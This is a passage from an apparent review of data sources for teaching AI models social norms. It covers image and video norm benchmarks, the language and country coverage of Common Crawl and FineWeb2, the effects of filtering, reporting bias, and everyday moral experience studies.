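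The corpus has 1,387 texts from 1995 to 2017 and 819 images from 2001 onwards. Everything Gallant does is labelled acceptable and everything Goofus does unacceptable, so nobody had to judge the behaviour. Small classifiers trained on the illustrated items reached 72.3% accuracy from images alone, 72.9% from text alone and 76.8% from both. The gain from combining them is about six test items. Al Nahian and colleagues removed the names from the text, but the drawings still show the same two boys, so an image classifier could have learned to recognise Goofus instead of bad behaviour.

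Text classifiers trained on the larger text-only set reached 94%. That set had only 177 more training examples, which would not normally add 21 points, so the two sets probably differ in some other way. Al Nahian and colleagues do not report a human score. They note that their classifier had difficulty classifying an example in which a boy says he thinks he broke his father's camera and is sorry, because it combines bad damage with a good confession.

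MoralCLIP handles the last step, matching, by comparing embeddings. It builds on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into embeddings and places matching ones close together. Condez and colleagues also wanted items with similar moral content to lie close together. They used five categories from a psychological theory called Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each can appear in an image as a virtue or a vice. If *A* is the set of moral labels on a picture and *B* the set on a caption from another picture, their moral similarity is

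2 × |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*| − 1.

The label similarity is 1 when the labels are identical and −1 when none match. For example, a picture labelled with care and loyalty shares one of two labels with a caption labelled only with care, so their label similarity is 0. Alongside CLIP's ordinary objective, training penalises the squared difference between the label similarity and the similarity of the two embeddings.

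The change clearly affected search results. Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs, while MoralCLIP returned people working together, two people talking and a friendly dog. On a standard measure of how well a model finds images that share a moral label, MoralCLIP scored 72 out of 100, compared with 42 for CLIP. MoralCLIP is useful for finding related material, but it does not identify the norm that the handshake follows.

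The labels are less reliable than the collection's size suggests. Of the 15,000 image-caption pairs, 2,401 came from a set of photographs that 2,716 people had rated. A classifier trained on those photographs labelled the rest. Condez and colleagues compared the classifier's labels with the majority view of human annotators on 200 images, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.45 for care and 0.02 for authority. They take the results as validation, but the authority labels look close to worthless. The annotators did not agree much with each other either.

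### A plate with four fish

Most of the images in *NormViz* began as written norms. One item shows a guest at a celebration in Japan giving a ceramic plate decorated with four koi. It presumably started as a sentence in a text collection advising against gifts in fours. GPT-4o restated each norm, picked out the key object and checked that the norm was visible. It then described one picture that shows the norm being broken and a neutral one with the same object, here a plate with three koi. Image generators produced most of the pictures, and software discarded those that did not match their descriptions.

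Three annotators from that country then classified each picture as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral, and could disagree with the intended label. A pair entered the benchmark only if a majority agreed on each picture's label and the two labels differed. The plate with four fish is inappropriate, and the one with three is neutral.

A viewer from outside Japan would probably see an attractive gift and call it appropriate. Someone who knew that koi are a popular motif in Japan might be even more confident. The problem is that one Japanese word for four, *shi*, sounds like the word for death, which the picture can't show. A viewer who only partly knew the rule might wrongly call the three-fish plate lucky, or object to four fish on a plate in a restaurant, where it isn't a gift. *NormViz* cites a 1952 folklore article for the association with death. The Japanese annotators are better evidence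 of how people react now, though there were only three.

The finished benchmark has 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, selected from 8,456 candidates. Only 14.6% of the pairs contrast a followed norm with a broken one. Another 63.7% pair a followed norm with a neutral picture, and 21.7% pair a broken norm with a neutral picture. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so random guessing among the three labels would succeed about 11% of the time. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 25.3%. *NormViz* gives no human score, although people from the relevant country would presumably do well, since the correct answers are based on their majority view.

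Most models were much worse at recognising inappropriate behaviour than appropriate behaviour. One reason may be that broken norms are unusual, and models tend to default to the usual case. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on pictures that deliberately defy common expectations, though these pictures did not test norms. The best closed model scored about 60% and people scored 96%. Targeted training helps somewhat. Training on about 64,000 generated images with explanations raised the *NormViz* score of a small open model, Qwen3-VL 4B, from 14.9% to 27.7%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash.

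### From a clip to a norm

Video needs more steps, because someone has to decide where an event begins and ends, what people said and who did what. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses clips from four American and four Chinese television shows, including *Friends* and the Chinese sitcom *Home with Kids*. Software split the clips into 15-second segments, a length that typically contains one norm, though a fixed-length segment can still end between an insult and the apology for it.

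Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted an entry from each segment. The entry states the context, the kind of norm, the specific norm, the person it applies to, whether that person followed or broke it, and the verbal and non-verbal evidence. Three annotators who had grown up in the relevant country then corrected each draft. Keeping track of people was a common difficulty, and the American annotators changed the field identifying the person more often than any other, in 29% of cases. For sound recordings, software can separate the speakers by voice. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, used such software with Danish speech recognition to turn 347 episodes of a radio advice programme into 3,023 written dilemmas.

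In one segment from *VIDEONORMS*, a woman in an office greets a man with "Hey Gorgeous, How's it going?" The draft entry classes this as a greeting, gives the norm that Americans use informal greetings in casual settings, and marks the norm as followed, citing her words and friendly tone. This label covers only the informality of the greeting, not whether it is appropriate to call a colleague gorgeous. A Chinese viewer judging by the office setting might apply a more formal norm. The project's Chinese instructions describe formal greetings with a polite "hello", a nod or slight bow, and sometimes a two-handed handshake for senior people. An American, in turn, could mistake "Have you eaten?", which the same instructions list as a greeting between friends, for an invitation.

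Gemini's drafts were much less reliable for Chinese shows than for American ones. Annotators changed 18% to 26% of the fields for each American show and 42% to 53% for each Chinese one. All three annotators agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones. Varimalla and colleagues kept 542 items with sufficient agreement as a benchmark and tested whether seven open models could tell if a given norm was followed or broken. The best F1 scores were 71.5 for the American items, from InternVL3.5, and 64.9 for the Chinese ones, from LLaVA-OneVision, with no human score for comparison.

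Varimalla and colleagues also tested InternVL3.5 with parts of the input missing. On American items, adding video to the transcript raised its score only from 69.4 to 71.5. On Chinese items, it scored 42.5 from the transcript alone, 61.5 from the video alone and 56.4 from both. They speculate that Chinese transcripts are poorer or that Chinese speakers convey more through gesture, gaze and posture. Correcting the transcripts by hand would be an easy way to test the first explanation. The models received still frames and a transcript, so their input lacked the friendly tone that helped to justify the greeting's label.

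### Staged and natural footage

Much of this material shows invented behaviour. Writers put conflict into films and television because it holds an audience, and Varimalla and colleagues chose comedies partly because jokes often break norms. Violations make up 36% of their American benchmark items and 17% of the Chinese ones. Those figures describe the selected scenes and would be a poor guide to how often people in either country are rude. The comic strip is even less representative, since Goofus and Gallant are ideal types, unlike most children.

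Fiction can still be evidence of what a society expects. *Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation* (Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell, 2021) compares 70 years of dialogue from Bollywood, the Mumbai-based Hindi film industry, with that of Hollywood films, assuming that popular films reflect social norms in some form. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) relies less on the films themselves, because its norms come from annotators in China, India, Iran and the United States who read film plots and wrote down the norms they saw in them.

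Emotions on screen need particular care. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023) summarises psychological research which found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, and that shame is more acceptable in Japan. Actors also have to make their characters' emotions visible to the audience. A model that learned what pride looks like from American films might therefore miss it in a Japanese family's home video.

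Photographs tend to leave out bad behaviour. People pose for stock pictures, and few upload a picture of themselves being unkind. Condez and colleagues searched 10 million images from LAION, a large collection of images from the web, and found that morally charged content was rare and usually benign, partly because the collection had already been filtered. They used LAION only for neutral examples.

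Only 7.2% of the pairs in *NormViz* use real photographs, partly because pictures of the right behaviour are hard to find. Generated pictures avoid this shortage but make an easier test. On single images, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 58.4 for generated pictures and 37.0 for real photographs, which have more clutter and variety. A developer who tested only on generated pictures would overestimate how well the model performs in use.

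Unscripted recordings are closer to ordinary life but still selected. The dilemmas on the Danish radio programme come from real listeners, but Kostiuk and colleagues note that its editors may favour entertaining cases and that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. First-person video has no such editor, but it comes from volunteers who wear a camera. The volunteers and the people around them may behave better while the camera is running, and the volunteers can take it off before a quarrel or a funeral.

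## How much of the world's languages and places do the sources cover?

Nearly all the text in the collections described so far, and most of the pictures and footage, came from material that people had already published or broadcast. Coverage is easiest to measure for text, because Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has been copying web pages since 2008 and publishes statistics on what it finds. It releases a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Many models are therefore likely to have the same gaps as the crawl.

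### Languages in the crawl

Common Crawl uses a language detector to identify the main language of each web page, and publishes the percentage of pages in each language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists these percentages for a March 2026 crawl alongside each language's number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column of the table divides one by the other.

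| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Share per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | under 2.7 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 4.4 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 10.3 |

English has about four times as many speakers as Arabic but 63 times as many pages. Chinese has nearly three-quarters as many speakers as English but about an eighth as many pages. Czech, with 10 million speakers, has more pages than Arabic. The proportions had hardly changed by July 2026. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English then made up 40.6% of pages and Arabic still 0.65%. Hindi is not among the benchmark's 30 languages, but *Chitrakshara*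 (2026), a dataset of Indian-language web pages with their images, reports that it makes up 0.2% of Common Crawl.

These figures are shares of pages, which can be anything from a long memoir to a list of shoe sizes. Mortazavi and colleagues warn against treating them as shares of websites or of words. The figures also don't measure how many people read each page. The detector recognises only 160 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so it cannot correctly label a page in any other language. Burkert and colleagues think the figures for many languages in non-Latin scripts are too low because the detector misses some of their pages.

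English's lead also includes a growing amount of text that AI wrote or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the proportion of Common Crawl pages that contain such text. This proportion has grown faster among English-only pages than among pages in other languages, by about six percentage points a year in the most recent period, up to August 2026. Such pages add little evidence of how people behave, even if they discuss the subject at length.

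Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's tiny share to a different cause, the dominance of English on the Philippine web. A Filipino blogger who describes her grandmother's funeral in English adds to the English total. Counts by language can therefore understate how much the web records about a people, though they do show how little of it is in the language they speak at home.

Burkert and colleagues also had models translate English text into 29 languages and back. The quality of the resulting text had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Newer models have been closing the gap between languages. Gaps in knowledge of customs may be harder to close than gaps in translation, because a model can learn grammar from almost any text but can learn about funerals only from text that mentions them.

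### Whether the text is missing from the web

OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, gives very different figures in its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026). It estimates that English accounts for 20% of all web pages, Chinese for 19%, Hindi for 3.8% and Arabic for 3.7%. If these estimates are right, Common Crawl holds about a quarter of the Chinese text one would expect, a twentieth of the Hindi and less than a fifth of the Arabic. Much of the missing text would then already exist online, but the crawler would not be reaching it.

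OBDILCI's main argument is that surveys of websites exaggerate English by ignoring translations. They may count a hotel site with pages in English, French and Thai only as English. OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) used a new detector that looks for every language version and found that 22% of the pages on the million most-visited sites were in English, compared with a widely quoted figure of 50%. Ignored translations do not explain the difference from Common Crawl, which counts each page separately and would count the hotel's Thai pages as Thai if it fetched them.

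The whole-web figures are also estimates from a model. On the million sites that OBDILCI measured, only 2.8% of pages were in Chinese and 0.75% in Hindi. OBDILCI attributes these low shares to the list of sites, whose compilers rely on sources that mostly track Western traffic, and refuses to extrapolate from it. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves the 19% estimate for Chinese without direct confirmation.

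Common Crawl may miss text because of how its crawler chooses pages. The crawler gives priority to addresses that are only a few links away from other sites, so a village association's site in Malayalam, with two or three links pointing to it, would probably rank low. No crawler can copy private messages.

### Places

A web address often ends in a country code, such as .de for Germany, and Common Crawl groups these endings by continent. So far in 2026, European endings account for 29.7% of its pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. Germany's ending alone accounts for 4.4%, about seven times the share of all African endings combined. The African share rose from 0.03% in 2009 to 0.6% in 2024 and is the same so far in 2026.

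In one crawl from early 2025, Common Crawl collected 103 million pages from Germany's country domain (.de), 17.9 million from India's (.in) and 1.6 million from Nigeria's (.ng). Iceland's domain (.is) also had nearly 1.6 million, though Iceland has fewer than half a million people and Nigeria has more than 200 million.

Web endings are a crude guide to where people live, however. About 45% of pages end in .com or .net and could come from anywhere, which is presumably why North American endings make up only 1.6%. Many Nigerian businesses and bloggers surely use .com as well. By contrast, the Pacific state of Tuvalu had 5.2 million pages in the 2025 crawl, more than Nigeria and Pakistan together, because broadcasters like its ending, .tv. The figures show that African pages are scarce, but they are too rough to measure how scarce.

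### Languages known mainly from the Bible and Wikipedia

For most smaller languages, the kind of text is as much of a problem as the amount. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed almost 100 web crawls from 2013 to 2024 into a training collection of 5 billion documents in languages other than English. They count each pair of language and script separately, so Arabic in Arabic letters and Arabic in Latin letters are two entries. About 1,300 of the 1,868 pairs (70%) draw more than half of their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

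The Bible contains a great deal about how people behaved in the ancient Near East. In Matthew's Gospel, flute players and a noisy crowd gather at the house of a girl who has died, and the crowd laughs at Jesus when he says she is only sleeping. A norm extractor run on this passage in a language of Papua New Guinea would find a death, music and laughter, and could attribute them to people who have never had flute players at a funeral. A model trained on the same text might learn to write grammatical sentences in the language without learning anything about how its speakers mourn, greet their in-laws or settle a debt.

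Wikipedia is more recent and covers more subjects, but its articles are about things like towns, plants and footballers. An editor would remove a personal story, such as one about somebody's brother getting the giggles. Wikipedia may have an article on a people's funeral customs, but in a small language it could easily be a translation of an outsider's account.

If a developer compared norms across these 1,300 pairs, the norms would seem to agree remarkably well, because much of the text is the same book in different languages. The developer could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that the norms are universal.

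The 70% figure is a share of languages, not of text, and most of the collection's text is in large languages with far more varied sources. The language detector may also account for part of the figure. Penedo and colleagues used GlotLID, whose training on Bible text may make it better at recognising scripture than everyday writing. Still, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in *Omnilingual MT*, a Meta project to translate 1,600 languages. They found that large multilingual collections have too much formal and religious writing and too little dialect and colloquial speech. They add that enlarging such collections does not reliably broaden their coverage.

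Larger languages have a milder form of this problem. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply 5.3% of FineWeb2's Arabic pages and 6.5% of its Amharic pages, compared with 0.2% of its Chinese pages. News in general also seems to be more available than other writing. *Infini-News* (2026) indexes 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive, of which about 2.4% are in Arabic and 1.5% in Hindi. Both shares are several times those languages' shares of ordinary web pages.

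### What filters remove

Developers rarely train on a raw crawl, and the simplest filter keeps only English. In the English collection that preceded FineWeb2, a document passed if the language detector was at least 65% confident that it was English, and about 40% of documents did. An English-only corpus still contains plenty about life in Indonesia or Brazil, but it comes from travellers, emigrants, journalists and residents who choose to write in English.

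The effects of "quality" filters are less obvious. These filters check, for example, how often words repeat, how long the average word is and how many lines end in punctuation. Rules that suit English can fail badly in other languages. Thai and Chinese do not put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would produce very long "words" and might reject good pages. Penedo and colleagues therefore used word-splitting software suited to each language and set their thresholds from each language's statistics.

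To choose among possible rules, they trained small models in each of nine languages on text with and without a given filter, then compared scores on tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common-sense reasoning. Quality here means whatever raises those scores. A rambling post about a quarrel at a wedding, with no full stops, would probably do little to raise a general-knowledge score, but someone studying conduct would want to keep it. The pipeline automatically applies the same filtering method to the other thousand or more languages, most of which lack suitable tests.

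For Swahili, models did best when Penedo and colleagues discarded almost 65% of the pages that the detector had labelled as Swahili. Many of those pages were presumably in other languages, but some must have been genuine Swahili. The team also compared its work with four widely used multilingual collections. None had more than a limited amount of Telugu or Swahili, and only two had enough Hindi for a modest training run. The unfiltered crawls had enough of all three languages for such a run. Part of the difference may be that the earlier collections drew on fewer crawls.

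Language filters also remove pictures, since image collections usually pair each picture with the text around it. If a collector keeps only pictures with English captions, a tourist's photograph of a Tamil funeral captioned in English is kept, while a relative's photograph of the same funeral captioned in Tamil is dropped.

### Counting languages

The number of languages in a collection, though often advertised, is a poor measure of coverage because one page is enough to add a language to the list. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which describes another large multilingual collection, sorts the languages in earlier collections by how much data each has. It counts 1,915 languages in FineWeb2, of which 10 have a high amount of data, 62 a medium amount, 49 a low amount and 1,794 (94%) a very low amount.

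The Gini coefficient measures this kind of inequality. It is 0 when every group has the same amount and approaches 1 when one group out of many has everything. It equals the sum of the differences between every pair of groups, divided by the number of groups times the total amount.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five language groups have equally many speakers and hold 3, 7, 15, 25 and 50 pages. The differences between the ten pairs of groups are 4, 12, 22, 47, 8, 18, 43, 10, 35 and 25, which add up to 224. Dividing this by the number of groups times the total number of pages gives 224 / (5 × 100) = 0.448.

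If every group doubled its pages, the differences and the total would both double, and the coefficient would still be 0.448. Suppose instead that a sixth group of the same size joins with a single page. The collection covers one more language, but the differences now add up to 319, and the coefficient rises to 319 / (6 × 101), or about 0.53. A collection can therefore add languages every year and still become less equal. A rising coefficient does not always mean that coverage has got worse. Here no group lost any pages, and the coefficient rose because the new language has so few.

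Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, found something similar in real datasets. They manually traced the origins of 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. These included 95 speech datasets, 104 video datasets and 3,717 text datasets, mostly of the kind developers use to adjust a model after pretraining. The datasets contain 608 languages, and their makers worked in 67 countries. Both numbers grew, but the Gini coefficients for languages and for countries stayed above 0.7, with no significant improvement since 2013.

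For comparison, five groups of equal size would have a coefficient of 0.7 if they held 1, 2, 3, 9 and 85 pages. A coefficient calculated over languages treats each language alike, but nobody would expect Fijian, with 350,000 speakers, to have as much data as Chinese. Some inequality between languages is therefore appropriate, but it should follow the number of speakers, and the Common Crawl figures suggest it doesn't.

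Ready-made datasets may cover languages even more unevenly than the web does. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of about 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. English has 18.5% of the world's speakers, 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages and 57.4% of the data on Hugging Face. The corresponding figures for Arabic are 4.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. The dataset figures depend on language labels that uploaders supply, often incompletely, so small differences mean little, but the gap between English and Arabic is large.

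### Pictures and footage

It is harder to tell which parts of the world images and video show, because a photograph has no language and many files don't record where they were taken. The audit by Longpre and colleagues counts languages only for text and speech, and it assigns each dataset to the country of the organisation that made it. Organisations in Africa and South America account for less than 0.2% of the content of each type, while those in North America and Europe account for 93% of the text and more than 60% of the hours of speech and video. An American university can compile videos filmed in Lagos, so the share of footage that shows African life is probably higher than 0.2%, though people in Africa had little say in which videos were included.

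Most speech and video data now comes from YouTube. Longpre and colleagues found nearly a million hours of each from that site, and less than 100,000 hours from the next most common source. Films, photo-sharing sites and recordings made for research used to supply a larger share. People in most countries upload to YouTube, which should help datasets cover more places, but only if their makers search in more than one or two languages.

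Pictures from web pages have the same language imbalance as the text. *Chitrakshara* reports that Indian languages make up only about 1% of Common Crawl, so it combined 95 crawls from 2013 to 2023 to collect enough material, and found some 230 million web addresses to work with. The pictures on a Hindi page also may not be Indian. An article on wedding etiquette may well use a stock photograph from California, which a model would then associate with Hindi advice.

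Recordings made specifically for a dataset give a clearer idea of who is shown. Wilson and colleagues report that Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, has 3,670 hours from 923 participants in 74 locations, an average of about four hours per person and 12 or 13 people per location. Seventy-four locations is good coverage for this field, but a dozen volunteers are too few to represent a city.

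### Widening the crawl

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. In December 2024 it announced the Web Languages Project, in which it asks speakers of other languages to submit the addresses of sites they know. Common Crawl adds these to the starting points from which its crawler follows links, so one address can lead to many pages. Submissions could also bring in sites that the crawler would otherwise leave until last because it ranks sites by links.

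Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, wrote that by September 2025 the project had received 266 contributions from 67 people and added more than 4,700 web addresses. In *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), Common Crawl's director listed support for under-represented languages among the organisation's current work. Each crawl contains more than two billion pages, so a few thousand addresses will not visibly change the share of English.

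Local forums could matter a good deal for the smallest languages. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, accounts for about 0.0001% of pages, or 2,000 in a crawl of two billion. The true number is probably higher, since the language detector is likely to miss some pages in Tibetan script. Even so, a single Bhutanese forum with a few hundred threads about neighbours, exams and weddings would be a substantial addition.

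## Which everyday situations go unrecorded?

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often people record them. It would remain even in a collection that covered every language and country equally. For example, a Bhutanese forum would add text in a language with little available data, but its threads about neighbours would probably be about quarrels. Few people in any language write about a neighbour who said good morning and went to work.

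### Why people leave things out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave this problem its machine-learning name, "reporting bias", in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. "Murdered" was more than four times as common as "hugged", and "inhaled" nearly six times as common as "exhaled". A program that extracted general facts from other large text collections found nearly a million mentions of people having eyes and fewer than 1,600 of people having spleens.

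Gordon and Van Durme explain much of this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. Everyone knows that people usually have two legs, so speakers mention how many legs a man has only if he is missing one. People also write about what they care about, so a report on a forest fire counts the houses that burned and ignores the chipmunks. Pride also affects what people report. "Won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Some unusual things go unrecorded too, such as a scratch on the left arm, which hardly anyone reports.

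Researchers can rarely measure the bias, because they need to know how often an event really happens. Traffic accidents are an exception. The table compares the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of mentions that Gordon and Van Durme found. The last column gives the number of mentions per crash.

| | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
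| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The ratios are rough, since the web text also covers other years, other countries and presumably films. Still, a plane crash got thousands of times as many mentions as a car crash. We can't calculate a similar ratio for kept promises, because nobody counts them the way a government agency counts crashes.

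Unusual events can nevertheless be good evidence of what is normal. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Schubert used simple text patterns to estimate how often people do ordinary things. For instance, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. In the blogger's funeral story, her brother's giggles were worth mentioning because mourners don't usually laugh, and her aunt's year of silence because relatives usually speak to each other. A model could learn both norms from the post and still badly misjudge how often people break them.

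### A simple model of recording

An event's share of the data depends on how often it happens and how often people record it. If *f* is the fraction of all events that are of one kind, and *r* is the fraction of those events that people record, then that kind's share of the record is

*fr* / (the sum of *fr* over all kinds of event).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 events in a town are routine and 100 are conflicts. If people record one routine event in 1,000 and one conflict in 10, the record contains on average 0.9 routine events and 10 conflicts. Conflicts are then 10% of the town's events but 10 / 10.9, or about 92%, of the record.

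Someone who knew the recording rates could undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. Dividing the 0.9 routine records by 1/1,000 gives 900 events, and dividing the 10 conflict records by 1/10 gives 100. Calculating each type's share of events requires only the ratio between the rates, and here conflicts are 100 times as likely to be recorded as routine events.

The correction depends heavily on that ratio. A researcher who guessed 10 would conclude that conflicts were 53% of life, and one who guessed 1,000 would conclude that they were 1%. The record doesn't show which guess is right.

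The correction also fails when a small sample contains no routine records, because dividing zero by the recording rate still gives zero. With an average of 0.9 routine records per 1,000 events, this would happen in about 41% of samples of that size. A bigger sample would solve this, but it wouldn't help if the routine events people record are unlike the rest, as they probably are. If someone writes about one shared breakfast in a thousand, it may be the one where a bird flew in, and the correction would count a thousand breakfasts like it.

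No correction works when the recording rate is zero. Suppose the town also had 500 events that nobody ever records, such as humiliations that people keep to themselves. The record would look the same, although conflicts would make up less than 7% of the town's events.

The losses described in earlier sections also multiply. To use invented numbers again, if people write about one conflict in 10, the crawler reaches one in five of those pages, and a filter keeps half of the crawled pages, then only one conflict in 100 gets into the training data. For speakers of a language that the detector doesn't recognise, the final rate could be close to zero however much they write.

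### What models learn from a biased record

A language model learns to predict text, so its probabilities may not match those of the events the text describes. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. If the prompt states that the speaker always reports the result, the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" should match the coin's. Otherwise, the model's probabilities may partly reflect which results people bother to mention.

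Language models recover some of what people leave unsaid. Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that pretrained models generalised well enough to improve their estimates for common but unmentioned actions and properties. But the models tended to overestimate very rare ones, which amplified the bias from their training text. These were early models, and current ones may do better.

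In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested whether more data makes up for what picture captions leave out. They looked at four things people seldom mention in captions: how many objects there are, where the objects are relative to each other, what happens before or after, and what is absent. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a large collection of web images, describe a spatial relation visible in the picture, and that only 0.1% mention something absent.

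Kamath and colleagues then tested 32 versions of an open copy of CLIP, trained on different amounts of data and with different model sizes. Scaling up did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning and barely improved the handling of negation. Counting improved, but reaching human level would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered the scores on three of the four tests. The researchers conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things, though a single comparison between two models is fairly weak evidence.

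People also captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Two captions mentioned something absent from the picture when the instruction was standard, and 52 did when the instructions asked for such details. People could evidently tell what was missing but had no reason to mention it unless asked.

The strongest commercial models in the test, which date from 2024, did much better than the open ones. OpenAI's o1 scored about 97% on both spatial and temporal questions but only 65% on negation, where people scored 100%. Newer models have replaced it and may have closed the gap. Their developers don't publish their training data, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from collecting what ordinary captions omit.

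Negation matters a good deal for conduct, though Kamath and colleagues did not test moral judgement. Much decent behaviour consists of not doing something, such as not reading a flatmate's letters or not staring at a stranger's scar. Photo captions rarely mention what people are not doing, for example that nobody at a funeral is laughing.

### Reddit dilemmas and random prompts

One way psychologists can sample moral life is to collect situations that people have chosen to write about. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dilemma and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. The team read several hundred posts and drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma. Participants then labelled 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on their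 answers labelled the rest.

The most common type, in 44.2% of posts, was doing something the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Overreacting to someone's behaviour appeared in 35.7% and failing to do what the other person expects in 24.0%. A post could belong to several types. About 80% of posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as with a mother, boyfriend or manager.

An earlier study by researchers at the Australian National University found 47 topics in 100,000 threads from the same forum. According to the university, the dilemmas were mostly about communication, family, friends, manners and relationships. They included misbehaving in-laws at weddings and the proper use of an office fridge. Many philosophers would call these matters of convention rather than morality, so the forum is a useful corrective to thought experiments about runaway trains.

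But people post a situation on the forum only if they think their conduct is open to dispute and are willing to describe it. A woman who returned a lost wallet has no reason to post, and a man who beats his wife is unlikely to ask others to judge him. Yudkin and colleagues note that the forum may miss extreme or clearly wrong acts. They also excluded posts with fewer than five comments, which presumably removed some of the less interesting dilemmas.

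To check whether Reddit users are unusual, Yudkin and colleagues asked a representative sample of 510 American adults to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The types of dilemma had similar frequencies in the two samples (correlation 0.73), although unintended harm was the most common type among the surveyed adults. This is good evidence that the forum reflects the dilemmas of Americans in general. The survey doesn't show how common dilemmas are compared with the rest of life, because the researchers asked only about dilemmas.

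The other way is *experience sampling*, which prompts people at random moments and asks what has just happened. In *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014), 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada received five signals a day on their smartphones for three days. Each time, they said whether in the past hour they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act, or answered "none of the above". The prompts came whether or not anything worth telling had happened.

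Of the 13,240 responses, 28.9% reported a moral or immoral event. Good deeds made up slightly more than half of these events, whereas a post on the Reddit forum starts from the suspicion that someone did wrong. About half of the events concerned care or harm, 14% fairness and 13% honesty. Excluding events that people had only heard about, 64% took place in public and 23% in the participant's own home. Yudkin and colleagues used different categories, so the percentages for content aren't exactly comparable, but disputes between people who know each other well are clearly more common on Reddit.

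Hofmann and colleagues also found a reporting bias. Participants were more likely to report doing or receiving a moral act than an immoral one, but they heard about immoral acts more than twice as often as moral ones. Much of what they heard came from conversation, so the bias towards wrongdoing seems to begin before anyone writes anything down.

Experience sampling misses some situations too. The signals came only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., and people probably don't answer their phones in the middle of a quarrel or a funeral. Participants also judged their own behaviour. Bollich (2015) warns that self-reports are an inadequate substitute for measuring what people do, but adds that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in everyday life.

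The wording of the question also affects which situations get recorded. Hofmann and colleagues called moral experiences "surprisingly frequent", but *Moral Virtues Are Often Relevant in Daily Life, but "Morality" Is Not* cites the same study as a sign that morality may be surprisingly absent from everyday life. Its four daily-life studies asked 1,663 people in North America, Germany and China about morality and about 12 specific virtues, such as honesty and kindness. As the title indicates, the virtues were often relevant and "morality" was not. Someone who lets a colleague finish a sentence might call it polite or kind without thinking of it as a moral act.

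*A Cross-Cultural Study of Everyday Moral Experiences* (Navajas, Murray and Jiménez-Leal, 2024) describes an extension of the method to 20 countries on six continents. According to the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA-JTF1* page, the project will test whether the North American findings hold elsewhere, including what kinds of moral experience people have. The page gives no results, so for now the best published data on moral experiences at random moments come mostly from two rich, neighbouring countries.

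### The International Situations Project

In a larger project, researchers asked about situations of any kind, moral or not. In the project's grant proposal, UC Riverside pointed out that most earlier comparisons covered only one category of situation, such as those that affect self-esteem, in two countries, usually the United States and Japan. Anthropologists had described daily life in far more places but generally avoided comparing those places.

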